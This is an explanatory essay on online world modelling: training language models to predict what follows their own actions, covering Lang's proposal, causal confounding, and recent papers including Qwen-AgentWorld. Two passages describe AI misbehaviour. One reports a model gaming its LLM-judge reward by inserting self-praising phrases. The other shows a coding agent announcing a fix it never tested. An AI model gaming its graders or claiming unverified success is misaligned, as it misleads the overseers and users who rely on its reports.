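# Online World Modelling: Scaling Laws for Predicting What Users and Environments Do Next

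## The proposal and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers build one mostly by static pretraining, in which they fix a corpus of web pages, books and code before training starts, then adjust the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually follow. They track progress with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gave to the tokens that occurred, so a lower loss is better. This loss falls in a regular way as models, corpora and computing budgets grow. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a trend that predicts loss or performance from model size, data or compute. Scaling laws gave companies a reason to pay for ever larger training runs.

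Once trained, a language model answers people, runs commands, searches the web and edits files, and what it does changes what it sees next. Online world modelling is the idea that developers should keep training the model while it is in use, to predict what comes back after its own actions. Control engineers and robotics researchers have long built models that predict the results of actions. In November 2024, Leon Lang, an AI safety researcher, posted a short note on the discussion forum LessWrong that turned the idea into a claim about where the next gains from scaling language models would come from.

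### Lang's note

That month, news organisations reported from inside the laboratories that larger base models (models that have had only pretraining) had improved less than their developers had hoped. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* covered the reports and the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "there is no wall."

In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, Lang accepted that something had slowed and thought the laboratories were "still in some way scaling the wrong thing". A model learns to predict a static dataset from the internet, but later it has to deal with users and the world. To do that well, it must understand what its own actions lead to. In causal inference terms, it must learn an interventional distribution, P(X | do(A)), which gives the probabilities of outcomes X when someone imposes an action A. Lang expected further progress if large laboratories work out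 how to predict observations online, through their models' continuing interactions with users and the world. He knew of no laboratory that was doing this and guessed that none had fully worked out how.

That guess is the weakest step because companies publish little about how they train, so their silence is poor evidence either way. Lang put little weight on the note, writing that he had never discussed the idea with anyone in detail and that a brief conversation might change his mind.

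He described the mechanism more clearly in a comment from earlier in 2024, which appears in *All of Leon Lang's Comments + Replies*. He was responding to the worry that a model changes the world by acting in it, and so encounters situations unlike its training data. He proposed letting the model act, then having it predict and learn from the tokens it receives in response.

How well the diagnosis fits depends on what kind of slowdown occurred. In another post on the same page, Lang complained that people who said scaling was breaking down might mean any of six different things. For example, the loss might have stopped falling as expected. Or it might still be falling as expected while the model gets no better at tasks, or improves too slowly to justify the expense. A badly chosen prediction target would explain the last two cases but would do much less to explain the first. One commenter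 added that the press reports also mentioned a shortage of high-quality text. Records of interaction could ease that shortage simply by adding data, whether or not predicting the results of one's own actions has any special benefit. A test of the proposal therefore has to separate the benefit of more data from any benefit of predicting those results.

### One session, token by token

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program whose tests fail. The agent runs the tests and gets a log of errors. It edits a file, and the editing tool confirms the change. The agent then tells the user that the problem is fixed. The user replies, annoyed that the export button has stopped working and that the agent never reran the tests.

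An action is anything the model outputs that can change what happens next. In this example, the actions are the test command, the edit and the answer to the user. An observation is anything that comes back, such as the log, the confirmation or the complaint. The environment is everything that responds to the model's actions, including both the terminal and the user. Counting the user as part of the environment is slightly odd in everyday speech, but it keeps the terms simple. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, with its actions and observations in order, and interaction data consists of such records.

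Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, supplies a notation that fits the session. Write $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$, meaning all observations and actions so far, $a_t$ for the action the model takes at that point, and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows. With the label for the task left out, the probability of an action and its result together splits into two factors:

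$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\pi$ is the policy, the model in its role of choosing actions: given this error log, how likely is it to make this edit? The other factor is the world model: given the log and the edit and the cheerful answer, how likely is this complaint? A single language model can fill both roles with one set of weights, because each comes down to giving probabilities to the next tokens. Only the place in the record differs. (Zhu uses "world model" more broadly, to take in video generators and systems that predict compressed internal representations. The proposal needs only the narrow sense, a model that predicts the next observation from the history and the action taken.)

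Training the world model maximises the sum of $\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ over recorded steps, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss on the observation tokens. Suppose an agent announces a fix without checking it, and the next observation is a complaint about untested changes. If the model gave that complaint a probability of 0.05, the loss on it is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model learns to expect such complaints and raises the probability to 0.4 in the same circumstances, the loss drops to about 0.9.

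The model has to condition on the action. Zhu also describes predictors that leave out the current action, and notes that they implicitly average over the behaviour in the data. For example, a predictor that forecast the next test log without seeing the edit would average over the edits programmers tend to make, so it would be little help to an agent choosing between two edits.

The records for this objective could come from any source, including old logs from other people's terminals. "Online" means that the rollouts come from the model itself while it is in use, and that training repeats as new ones arrive. Data that the current version of the model has produced are called on-policy. Online observation prediction is the whole loop of acting, recording, predicting and updating. A developer who runs this loop for months also faces the problem of continual learning, which is to acquire new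 knowledge from a stream of experience while keeping the old.

Ordinary training treats the tokens of the example quite differently. Static pretraining takes a loss on every token in the corpus, error logs and angry replies included, but those logs and replies followed other people's actions. The later stages usually work on the model's own side of the record. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model good responses and commonly take the loss only on the response. In reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions followed by higher reward more likely, the update goes through the tokens the model emitted. Practice varies, but the common recipe looks like this:

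| Part of the session | Kind | Fine-tuning and RL, as commonly done | Online observation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Observation | Input only | Input only, since no action came before it |
| Test command | Action | Trained on | Input only |
| Error log | Observation | Input only | Prediction target |
| Edit to the file | Action | Trained on | Input only |
| Tool's confirmation | Observation | Input only | Prediction target |
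| Answer to the user | Action | Trained on | Input only |
| User's complaint | Observation | Input only, or cut off as the end of the session | Prediction target |

In the common recipe, the model reads the error log and uses it to choose an edit, but no part of the training teaches the model to predict the log. The complaint is used even less, because it often arrives after the last action, when it can no longer inform what the model does.

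### Four ways to learn from a complaint

People use "learning from deployment" to describe at least four ways a system can use a user's complaint. These differ in their training target and in whether the model's weights change at all.

Under observation prediction, the complaint itself is the target. The model is trained to give high probability to those words, or words like them, after that edit and that answer, so it learns what tends to follow. This training alone does not make the model less likely to repeat the behaviour, because a model can predict a complaint accurately and still provoke it.

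RL on rewards derived from user behaviour first converts a user's complaint into a number, say −1, using a rating button, a classifier or a rule. Training then lowers the probability of the actions that led to the complaint. This changes the agent's behaviour directly, but the number leaves out most of what the user wrote, since a complaint about the export button and a complaint about the agent's tone may both become −1.

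A developer can instead distil the feedback into the weights. A copy of the model reads the complaint and produces a better version of the earlier step, perhaps one where the agent reruns the tests before answering. The developer then trains the model to produce that version without seeing the complaint. The training target is the improved action, so the user's words affect the model only through the copy's revision.

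The method that takes the least compute leaves the weights frozen. The system writes a note, such as "rerun the tests before reporting a fix", to a file and loads it into the context of the next session. The policy behaves differently because its input has changed. The note takes up room in the context, but a user can read it and delete it, and deleting it leaves no trace in the model.

Lang proposed only observation prediction. A company with limited engineering time and computing power may have to choose between it and the other three methods, but a company that has the resources for several can combine them, since one session can supply a prediction target, a reward and a note. Zhu describes training a policy and an observation predictor jointly on top of a shared internal representation, so the combination is a recognised design. A product that improves by learning from its users therefore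 supports Lang's idea only if someone has separated the effect of the prediction loss from the effects of reward, distillation and memory.

### The replies

The sharpest objections in the comments on Lang's note, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, still hold. The user johnswentworth thought Lang had misread the debate. People who asked about barriers to scaling wanted to know whether doing the same things at larger scale would keep bringing gains as it had in recent years. It is always possible that someone might find a new thing to scale. Interaction was one guess, and johnswentworth listed others, including more computation when a model answers, synthetic data, and deeper integration of text with images and other media. None was yet a proven strategy. Another user, Raemon, agreed but observed that people who talk of a plateau usually also believe that AI built around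 language models will stall, which he thought was the wrong conclusion.

One of the listed rivals, extra computation at answering time, was already in use in OpenAI's o1 model. Platformer reported a claim by Noam Brown, who worked on o1, that letting a bot think for 20 seconds in a hand of poker had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow case, but by late December Jack Clark of Anthropic was arguing, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, that the talk of a wall was true only in a very narrow sense, because the techniques behind o3, o1's successor, meant that scaling was continuing. Lang's hypothesis remains untested, but continued progress after November 2024 cannot by itself show that online prediction was the missing ingredient, because computation at answering time can account for at least some of that progress.

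A new paper, *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* by Pearce and colleagues, had prompted the note, and Lang described it as being about exactly what he was talking about. The user p.b. objected, quoting the paper's statement that it trained on "a fixed offline dataset". That seems to settle that the paper offers no evidence about models that learn from their own fresh interactions, though it can still bear on whether world modelling scales.

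p.b. also objected that learning to act requires RL, which is "massively less data-efficient" than the self-supervised training behind today's models. In the terms of the example, that is a fair complaint about the reward route, where a whole session may yield one number. It misses observation prediction, which is itself self-supervised and gets a signal from every token of the error log. Zhu makes a parallel point about robots, whose actions may have only seven dimensions while a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values to predict. Sheer quantity can mislead, of course (much of a test log is timestamps and file paths). And the objection comes back one step later, because something still has to turn good predictions into good choices. A system might plan with its predictor, or practise inside it, but either way it needs a goal or a reward that the prediction loss does not supply.

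p.b. also had a broader doubt about what to scale. Nearly everyone agrees that one must scale the right thing, p.b. wrote, and text is a strong candidate because it compactly stores abstractions that human culture built over centuries. The comparison can be measured as an exchange rate, the number of static training tokens that one token of interaction data is worth for a given prediction loss. If text is as dense as p.b. believed, the rate could be well below one for general knowledge and still above one for the behaviour of terminals and impatient users. Nobody in the thread estimated it.

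Jonas Hallgren was also sympathetic but warned about the computation required. He pointed to active inference, a school that grew out of neuroscience and treats both perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. Its researchers had worked hard on efficient world modelling, he said, and found it difficult and computationally intensive. He expected scaling to break down for a while, then resume strongly once someone found the right algorithm.

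The strongest support came from cubefox, who credited another forum user, tailcalled, with the same idea two years earlier. Cubefox argued that a model that predicts text is imitating the people who wrote it and so cannot exceed their intelligence, while a model that predicts incoming sensory data has no such ceiling because it predicts reality more directly. The ceiling is open to dispute, since the internet describes objects falling on Earth, on the Moon and aboard the space station, and explains Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points this out and concludes that a text predictor can learn a good deal of the world's causal structure. It also holds that perfect next-token prediction would require far more than human ability. If that is right, the case for online prediction has to rest not on a ceiling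 set by human authors but on something a model can learn from the results of its own actions and cannot learn, or can learn only much less efficiently, from reading about other people's.

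## Why predicting the results of actions differs from predicting text

People act for reasons that written records often omit. A model trained on these records learns P(X | A), the probability of outcome X in cases where someone chose to take action A. An agent needs the interventional P(X | do(A)), the probability of X if the agent itself takes A. The two can differ greatly when the records leave out why people acted.

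### Restarting a machine

Suppose a corpus holds many sessions in which experts look after a fleet of machines. One machine in five is broken. The experts can tell which (the disk clicks, or a colleague phones), but what they know never reaches the log. They restart 90% of the broken machines and 10% of the healthy ones. A restart succeeds on 50% of broken machines and 95% of healthy ones. For every 1,000 sessions, the numbers are:

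| | Broken | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Restarts by the experts | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Successes among those restarts | 90 | 76 | 166 |
| Successes after restarting every machine | 100 | 760 | 860 |

In the records, a restart succeeds 166 times out of 260, or 64%. An agent that restarted every machine would succeed 86% of the time. Restarting works equally well in both cases, but the experts mostly restart broken machines, which make up 69% of their restarts and only 20% of the fleet. With $z$ for the machine's condition, $A$ for a restart and $X$ for success:

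$$P(X \mid A) = \sum_z P(X \mid A, z)\,P(z \mid A) = 0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.95 \times 0.31 \approx 0.64$$

$$P(X \mid do(A)) = \sum_z P(X \mid A, z)\,P(z) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.86$$

Only the weights on $z$ differ. A factor like $z$, which influences both the action and its result, is a confounder.

A model trained to predict these logs will learn the 64%, which is correct for the logs. If it then runs the fleet without seeing the machines' condition, it will underrate restarts by 22 percentage points. Once its own restart command is in the context, its implied probability that the machine is broken will also rise from 20% to 69%, because in the logs a restart was a sign of trouble. Its predictions for the rest of the session will then lean towards failed disks and calls to the supplier. The mistake it makes when it decides to do nothing may well be more dangerous. The experts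 left 740 machines alone, and only 20 of those were broken, so the model will take its own decision as evidence and put the probability that the machine is healthy at 97%.

More logs of the same sort only make the 64% estimate more precise, and the loss doesn't reveal the error. On the logs, the average cross-entropy loss for the outcome of a restart is 0.65, the lowest possible for a forecast that ignores the machine's condition. When the model starts restarting machines at random, its loss falls to 0.53 because success is now more common and so easier to predict. A developer who watched only the loss would see an improvement, even though the correct forecast would have brought it to 0.40.

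The problem goes away if the log records the machine's condition. A broken machine restarts successfully half the time whether an expert chose to restart it or an agent did so blindly. So the harm from confounding depends on how often text omits something the person acting knew.

### Delusions in sequence models

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a developer generally cannot get an adaptive agent simply by training a language model on an expert's interactions and then carrying out the actions the model predicts.

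The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the training data contains a prize and P(prize | open) is 1. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability, P(prize | do(open)), is one half. The paper calls this error a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

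The error gets worse over repeated choices. In a second example, the best of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25%. The recorded expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. That failure should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any rival, to a third of their previous value. But a model that also counts its own pull as expert evidence multiplies those odds by six, so they end up double what they were before the failed pull. In the paper's sample runs of twenty rounds, a model that made this error settled on a wrong arm in two runs out of three. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, it found the best arm in all three. Six runs are too few to show how often the error leads to a wrong arm, but the factor of two follows directly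 from the set-up.

The remedy is to exclude the model's own choices from the evidence and keep the replies to them. Ortega and colleagues write that an agent cannot learn from its own actions, "but only from their effects". They warn that a language model retrained on a web corpus full of its own output will merely confirm its biases. This is a good reason for online observation prediction to use the agent's actions only as input and compute the loss on the replies.

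It is less clear how much this matters for a large language model. The paper's examples are small, and one is a hypothetical fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has said tacos. The paper expects little difference between seeing and doing when observations reveal most of the hidden information, as a long error log often does. It expects problems when the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more.

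Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a general theory on the same rule. An ideal learner starts with every computable program that could generate a whole history of actions and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then reweights them only by how well they predicted the world's responses, not its own actions. Nobody can run such a learner exactly, so the theory is a standard to compare methods against. Ortega describes the practical difficulty as getting from "what they do" to "what happens when I do it".

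### What a model's own actions repair

Suppose the model runs the fleet itself, still without seeing the machines' condition, and restarts half of them at random. Of the 500 machines it restarts, 100 are broken and 400 are healthy. The restart succeeds on 50 of the broken machines and 380 of the healthy ones, for a success rate of 86%. If the developer trains the model to predict these outcomes, its prediction moves from 64% to 86%, and nobody has to identify the confounder.

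The choice of which machines to restart does not have to be random. Suppose a warning appears in the log for 80% of broken machines and 5% of healthy ones, and the model restarts only machines with a warning. It then restarts 160 broken machines and 40 healthy ones. The restart succeeds on 80 of the broken machines and 38 of the healthy ones, or 59% of the total. Although low, 59% is the right forecast for a machine with the warning, whoever restarts it. The model can condition on the warning because it is in the history.

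In general, if the policy depends only on the history $h_t$ (plus the randomness of sampling), then once $h_t$ is known the action says nothing more about the hidden condition, and

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t)).$$

Ordinary next-token prediction on the observations then estimates the interventional distribution that Lang asked for. Ortega and colleagues reach the same result when they train an agent with memory on its own interactions. Their agent can learn what the environment will do from the environment's responses alone, but to learn what an expert would do, it needs an expert to name the right action in situations the agent has brought about. Training on the environment's responses is therefore much easier to run on a deployed model.

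The equation holds only if the record includes everything that shaped the action. Confounding returns if a developer strips out the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), or if a human operator who can hear the disks approves some commands and vetoes others. The data need not be on-policy, because the benefit comes from knowing what the actor knew. Logs from last year's version of the model are equally free of confounding, provided that they include all of that version's input and the machines have not changed. Companies that keep full logs of their agents therefore already have a lot of suitable data.

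The first of three remaining difficulties is that a model learns nothing about actions it never tries. Suppose it also has a slower repair that works 75% of the time. If it estimates that restarts work 64% of the time, when the true figure is 86%, it will always choose the slower repair and never collect the data that would correct its estimate. Deliberate exploration would fix this, but *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) explains that it can be slow and risky. In machine-learning engineering, a single action such as training a model can take days, and an agent experimenting in a live user account might move money or do something irreversible. A model that learns from fixed records avoids those risks but has to be pessimistic about whatever the records do not cover.

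Hidden state is another difficulty. The 86% prediction is correct on average but wrong for every individual machine, since the true chance is 50% for a broken machine and 95% for the others. Only a better observation helps, and an agent can get one by running a diagnostic, which a model that only reads text can't do. The world also changes. If the share of broken machines doubles to 40%, the success rate of a blanket restart drops to 77%, and a model that learned 86% is out of date. Repeated training can follow these changes, but always with a delay.

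### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

The restart case shows that a wrong world model can lead to bad choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general agents need a world model to make good choices, because habits learned without any ability to predict are not enough. Under their assumptions, anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

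The assumptions are strict:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state in full.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and faces transition probabilities that never change.
- The agent is deterministic and takes instructions in the form of goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences.
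- For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Roughly, one asks the agent to bring about either one pattern of outcomes or an incompatible one, and its first move shows which it is better placed to achieve. By varying the patterns and noting where the agent switches, one can bracket the underlying probability. For a transition with true probability $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

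$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with $P = 0.86$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 16 percentage points if the agent handles goals of 11 steps, and about 5 if it handles goals of 101 steps. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. The model can still be inaccurate about rare transitions, because the error may be large relative to a small $P$. An agent that cares only about the next state can provably be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities, so its policy need not reveal anything about them.

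They also tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved with goal length at about the predicted rate. The agents had learned from data generated by a random policy, so the data had no confounding.

For online world modelling, the theorem supports the choice of what to predict but not any particular training method. It shows that a general agent must contain the probability of the next state given an action, which is the interventional quantity. This holds however the agent acquired its policy, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no loss on any observation, would also contain a world model if it became general enough. In their discussion, Richens and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that "some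 amount of online learning will be necessary" for long tasks in domains nobody can model well in advance.

The assumptions also exclude much of what makes the restart case hard, including the machines' hidden condition and drifting failure rates. The original paper leaves open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. The title of a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), indicates that it offers an answer. The assumption that the environment's behavior stays fixed would still fail for a fleet of machines or a population of users.

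### Whether text already contains enough

*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* ties its diagnosis to "causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis", which holds that larger models and more data will by themselves produce general ability. As in the restart case, training on a fixed corpus rewards any correlation that holds in the corpus, including correlations that break once the model starts to act, and scale makes the model better at exploiting them. Ortega and colleagues make the stronger claim that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of interactions would not solve the problem, because the hidden factor shaped how often each sequence occurs. The exchange rate for logs like the experts' alone therefore has no finite value, since a model cannot learn the 86% from any number of such tokens.

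Tailcalled makes a different argument, which the restart case supports less well: a text predictor is an imitator and so cannot exceed its authors. If anything, this is too generous about actions, because a model that copies the experts without seeing the machines' condition restarts 26% of machines more or less at random, which is worse than what the experts do. The claim also looks wrong about knowledge, since much of what a corpus contains does not originate with its authors. The machine determines the success or failure recorded at the end of each log, and a model trained on a million logs can estimate how often each occurs better than any expert can. Imitation can also mean more than copying actions. In Ortega's theory, it means picking up a pattern and continuing it in new situations, and the pursuit of reward is one pattern a learner can pick up.

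Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that language models predict what people say and not what will happen. That is too strong, because a model that reads a program and predicts the error message that follows is predicting what will happen. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode about the company Sutton founded to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. This is a good argument for learning online, and it applies to the drifting fleet.

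A model cannot work out from restart logs alone how often restarting every machine would succeed, however well it understands them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that to predict the next token really well, a model has to understand whatever produced the text. On this view, a good enough model could grasp from the logs that experts restart machines they think are broken, and work out the 86% from there. But suppose that in a different fleet all machines are alike, experts restart 26% of them at random, and a restart works 64% of the time. Its logs would show the same pattern of restarts and results as the original fleet's, yet restarting every machine would succeed 64% of the time in this fleet and 86% in the original. Other text could help a model tell the two fleets apart, such as a maintenance manual with the instruction "restart if the disk clicks" or a single post-mortem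 explaining why someone restarted a machine.

Sutskever's argument therefore depends on the rest of the corpus, which is large. Zhu points out that training text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so next-token prediction can already teach a model, implicitly, how environments respond. Some of that text makes it easier than the restart logs do to separate an action's effect from the circumstances in which it was taken. Clinical trials assign treatments at random, and bug reports often describe the system's state before anyone touched it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the web is like this and how much is like the logs. I suspect that coding is well covered, since programmers write down much of what they see, and that the reactions of individual users are covered badly.

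Passive data can also teach a model how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, accept that passive learning is "inherently limited" but show that an agent can learn a general strategy for experimenting from it, if the agent can intervene once deployed. They trained an agent only to imitate an expert on a simple causal task, and at test time it identified and used causal links that had never appeared in its training data. A language model with that skill might restart ten machines, read the results in its context and revise its estimate without any change to its weights.

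This is a serious alternative to online training, at least within a session. But the lesson is lost when the context is cleared, and the next session repeats the same ten restarts. Sutskever himself seems to see a similar gap. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models' lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also accepts that predictive pretraining followed by tool use may scale into robust general intelligence, but contrasts this with the view that thinking in brains is tied to action and exploration from the start.

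## Training on recorded interaction before the agent acts

Finishing training before release is the most cautious way to teach a model what its actions lead to. A developer collects records of actions and the observations that followed them, trains a model to predict the observations, and then trains it to act. The developer can inspect the data before training on it, and users never interact with a model whose weights are still changing. The prediction stage uses the same loss as online observation prediction, the negative log-probability $-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t)$ summed over the records, but the records stay fixed instead of growing with the results of the model's latest actions.

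The developer also has some choice about what the model predicts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes two main options. Models of text games and running code usually predict the whole observation. Models of the web often predict only a description of what changed, because a page may run to thousands of tokens and a click changes only a handful of them. This focuses training on the action's effect, but one study in the survey found that such descriptions degraded fastest as agents planned further ahead.

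### Exploring around an expert's demonstrations

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Meta and Ohio State University, 2025) tests the recipe on small models. The method needs no reward and starts from expert demonstrations, which developers normally use only for imitation. At each situation in a demonstration, the researchers also execute several actions the expert did not take and record what the environment returns. If an agent enters an invalid date on a booking site, for example, the error message becomes a prediction target.

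One of their test environments, ALFWorld, simulates a household in text. In one example, the agent has to move two books to a bed and is standing at a desk with three books on it. The expert picks up a book. Among the alternatives, examining the desk returns "Nothing happens", and checking the inventory shows that the agent is carrying nothing. The demonstrations contain 21,031 expert actions. Adding eight alternatives for each action gave the researchers 189,279 examples for the prediction stage. They then trained the same model to imitate the expert.

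The table gives the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models tested on all eight benchmarks, and the range of gains across the three.

| Benchmark | Task | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Gain, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in text | 80.5 | 85.9 | 4.7 to 5.5 |
| ScienceWorld | Laboratory experiments in text | 54.7 | 57.0 | 2.3 to 5.5 |
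| TravelPlanner | Multi-day itineraries | 17.2 | 25.0 | 5.5 to 8.9 |
| BFCLv3 | Calling software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| SearchQA (F1 score) | Answering questions by search | 41.0 | 44.3 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| WebShop | Shopping on a simulated site | 47.3 | 58.6 | 4.6 to 18.4 |
| WebArena-Lite | Navigating realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 2.4 to 3.6 |

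Models did better with the prediction stage in all 24 comparisons. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, it raised the 8B model's score from 63.3% to 78.1%. The benefit remained after later RL with a real reward, when the same model scored 97.7% on the standard tasks with the prediction stage and 93.8% without it. More alternatives per situation generally helped.

Zhang and colleagues say they gave both versions the same number of training updates, so extra training should not explain the gains. But the ALFWorld details seem inconsistent with this. At the stated batch size of 16, one pass over the prediction examples takes about 11,800 updates, while the stated two passes over the demonstrations take about 2,600.

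A better control reuses the alternative actions without their results. The researchers trained a model to prefer the expert's action to each alternative, and it reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld before training collapsed. Both scores beat imitation but fall short of the prediction method, so the results of the actions do seem to help. In the paper's other method, the model compares these results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation and the action together. This did about as well as prediction on WebShop and ALFWorld and clearly better on TravelPlanner, at 32.2% against 25.0%.

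The alternative actions were also less "the agent's own" than the paper's description suggests. For the ALFWorld prediction data, the researchers drew them at random from the list of permitted actions, and for WebShop they mixed random actions with the model's proposals. Random choice keeps the records free of confounding, but trying nine actions from one situation means returning to that situation nine times, which is possible in a simulated household but not in a live customer account.

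### Predicting what code does

Meta's code-generation team used interaction data on a much larger scale to train Code World Model, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025, *CWM*). They trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in mid-training, a phase between general pretraining and training on tasks. World-modelling data made up 30% of the mid-training data.

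Much of that data records Python programs as they run. The action is the line Python executes, and the observation is the state of the local variables afterwards. For example, if a function sets y to 1 and then adds y × i to y for i = 0, 1 and 2, the model has to predict that y stays at 1, then becomes 2, then 6. The team traced more than 120 million functions like this. The traces are exact and easy to produce, but the program fixes each "action" in advance, so a model can learn from them how Python behaves but little about which step an agent should choose.

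A second set is closer to the case of the coding agent that failed to rerun its tests. The team had two existing models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 235B, repair bugs in about 3,150 software repositories. The models worked in isolated copies of each repository's software environment and produced 3 million trajectories. The team kept the failed repairs because they also show how the environment responds. It trained CWM on both the agents' commands and the environment's outputs, but left a random half of the outputs out of the loss because they varied so little.

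In trials of the data mix, repeating a dataset helped at first but eventually led to overfitting, so the team settled on one to four passes over each dataset. It also found that 30% of the mix had to be earlier pretraining data, or performance on standard tests would suffer.

It is hard to tell how much of CWM's ability comes from predicting observations. CWM solves 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, when it can generate several fixes and submit the best-ranked one, but it also had extensive RL on software tasks. For a cleaner comparison, Copet and colleagues gave 8-billion-parameter models the same 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and varied only the last trillion, with and without the execution traces and the agent trajectories. This measures the value of each dataset but doesn't isolate the value of predicting observations, because removing the trajectories also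 removes millions of examples of other models choosing actions. A direct test would keep the trajectories and remove only the loss on the observations.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao et al., 2026), the most extensive of the three projects. It used more than 10 million trajectories from seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to software. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model reads and predicts text descriptions of what is on the screen.

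The trajectories came from three sources. The main scalable one was the team's own infrastructure, where agents carried out automatically written tasks on virtual machines and tool servers. The team also cleaned up public material, such as recordings of terminal sessions and logs of tool calls, which included unusual workflows and rare errors. The rest were agent trajectories left over from developing other Qwen models.

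Training had three stages. The first continued pretraining with the prediction loss above, on trajectories mixed with specialist text on subjects such as medicine and law, because a model can't simulate a hospital's records system without some medical knowledge. Like Meta's team, the Qwen team found that the model learns little from many observations. It compared the words in each action with those in the reply, then applied the loss to all replies that added new information, 10% of boilerplate and 5% of replies that merely echoed the request. Text excluded from the loss stayed in the context, since later observations might depend on it.

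In the second stage, the team fine-tuned the model on 7,094 examples that reason step by step before predicting an observation. The third stage was RL that rewarded accurate prediction instead of task completion. The model wrote a predicted observation, and another language model scored it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Executable checks supplied a tenth of the reward where they were available. This stage therefore no longer minimises the negative log-probability of the observation. Unlike log-probability, the judge's score could be raised by self-praise, and the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. The team responded by requiring exact matches for predictable content and using the executable checks to anchor the reward.

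Zuo and colleagues tested Qwen-AgentWorld on AgentWorldBench, which they built from 2,170 steps that strong agents had taken on nine existing benchmarks. The model has to predict the observation at each step, and GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with what the real environment returned. Training raised the score of the 35-billion-parameter version from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100, and that of the 397-billion-parameter version from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4, which had no special training as far as Zuo and colleagues know, scored 58.3, only 0.4 points below the larger version. Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, which is unsurprising because the model has to predict what the web contains.

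The team also ran the RL stage on terminal data alone, starting from a model with no world-model training. Scores rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.8 on search and 11.5 on software engineering. The team attributes the gains outside terminals to general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is too few for terminal output to teach much about search results. The model may have been learning how to write predictions that the judge scores well.

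### Practising inside a simulator

Zuo and colleagues use the world model in two ways. In the first, it replaces the environment while another model, the agent, learns to act. The agent issues a command, the world model writes the output, and RL rewards the agent for completing the task.

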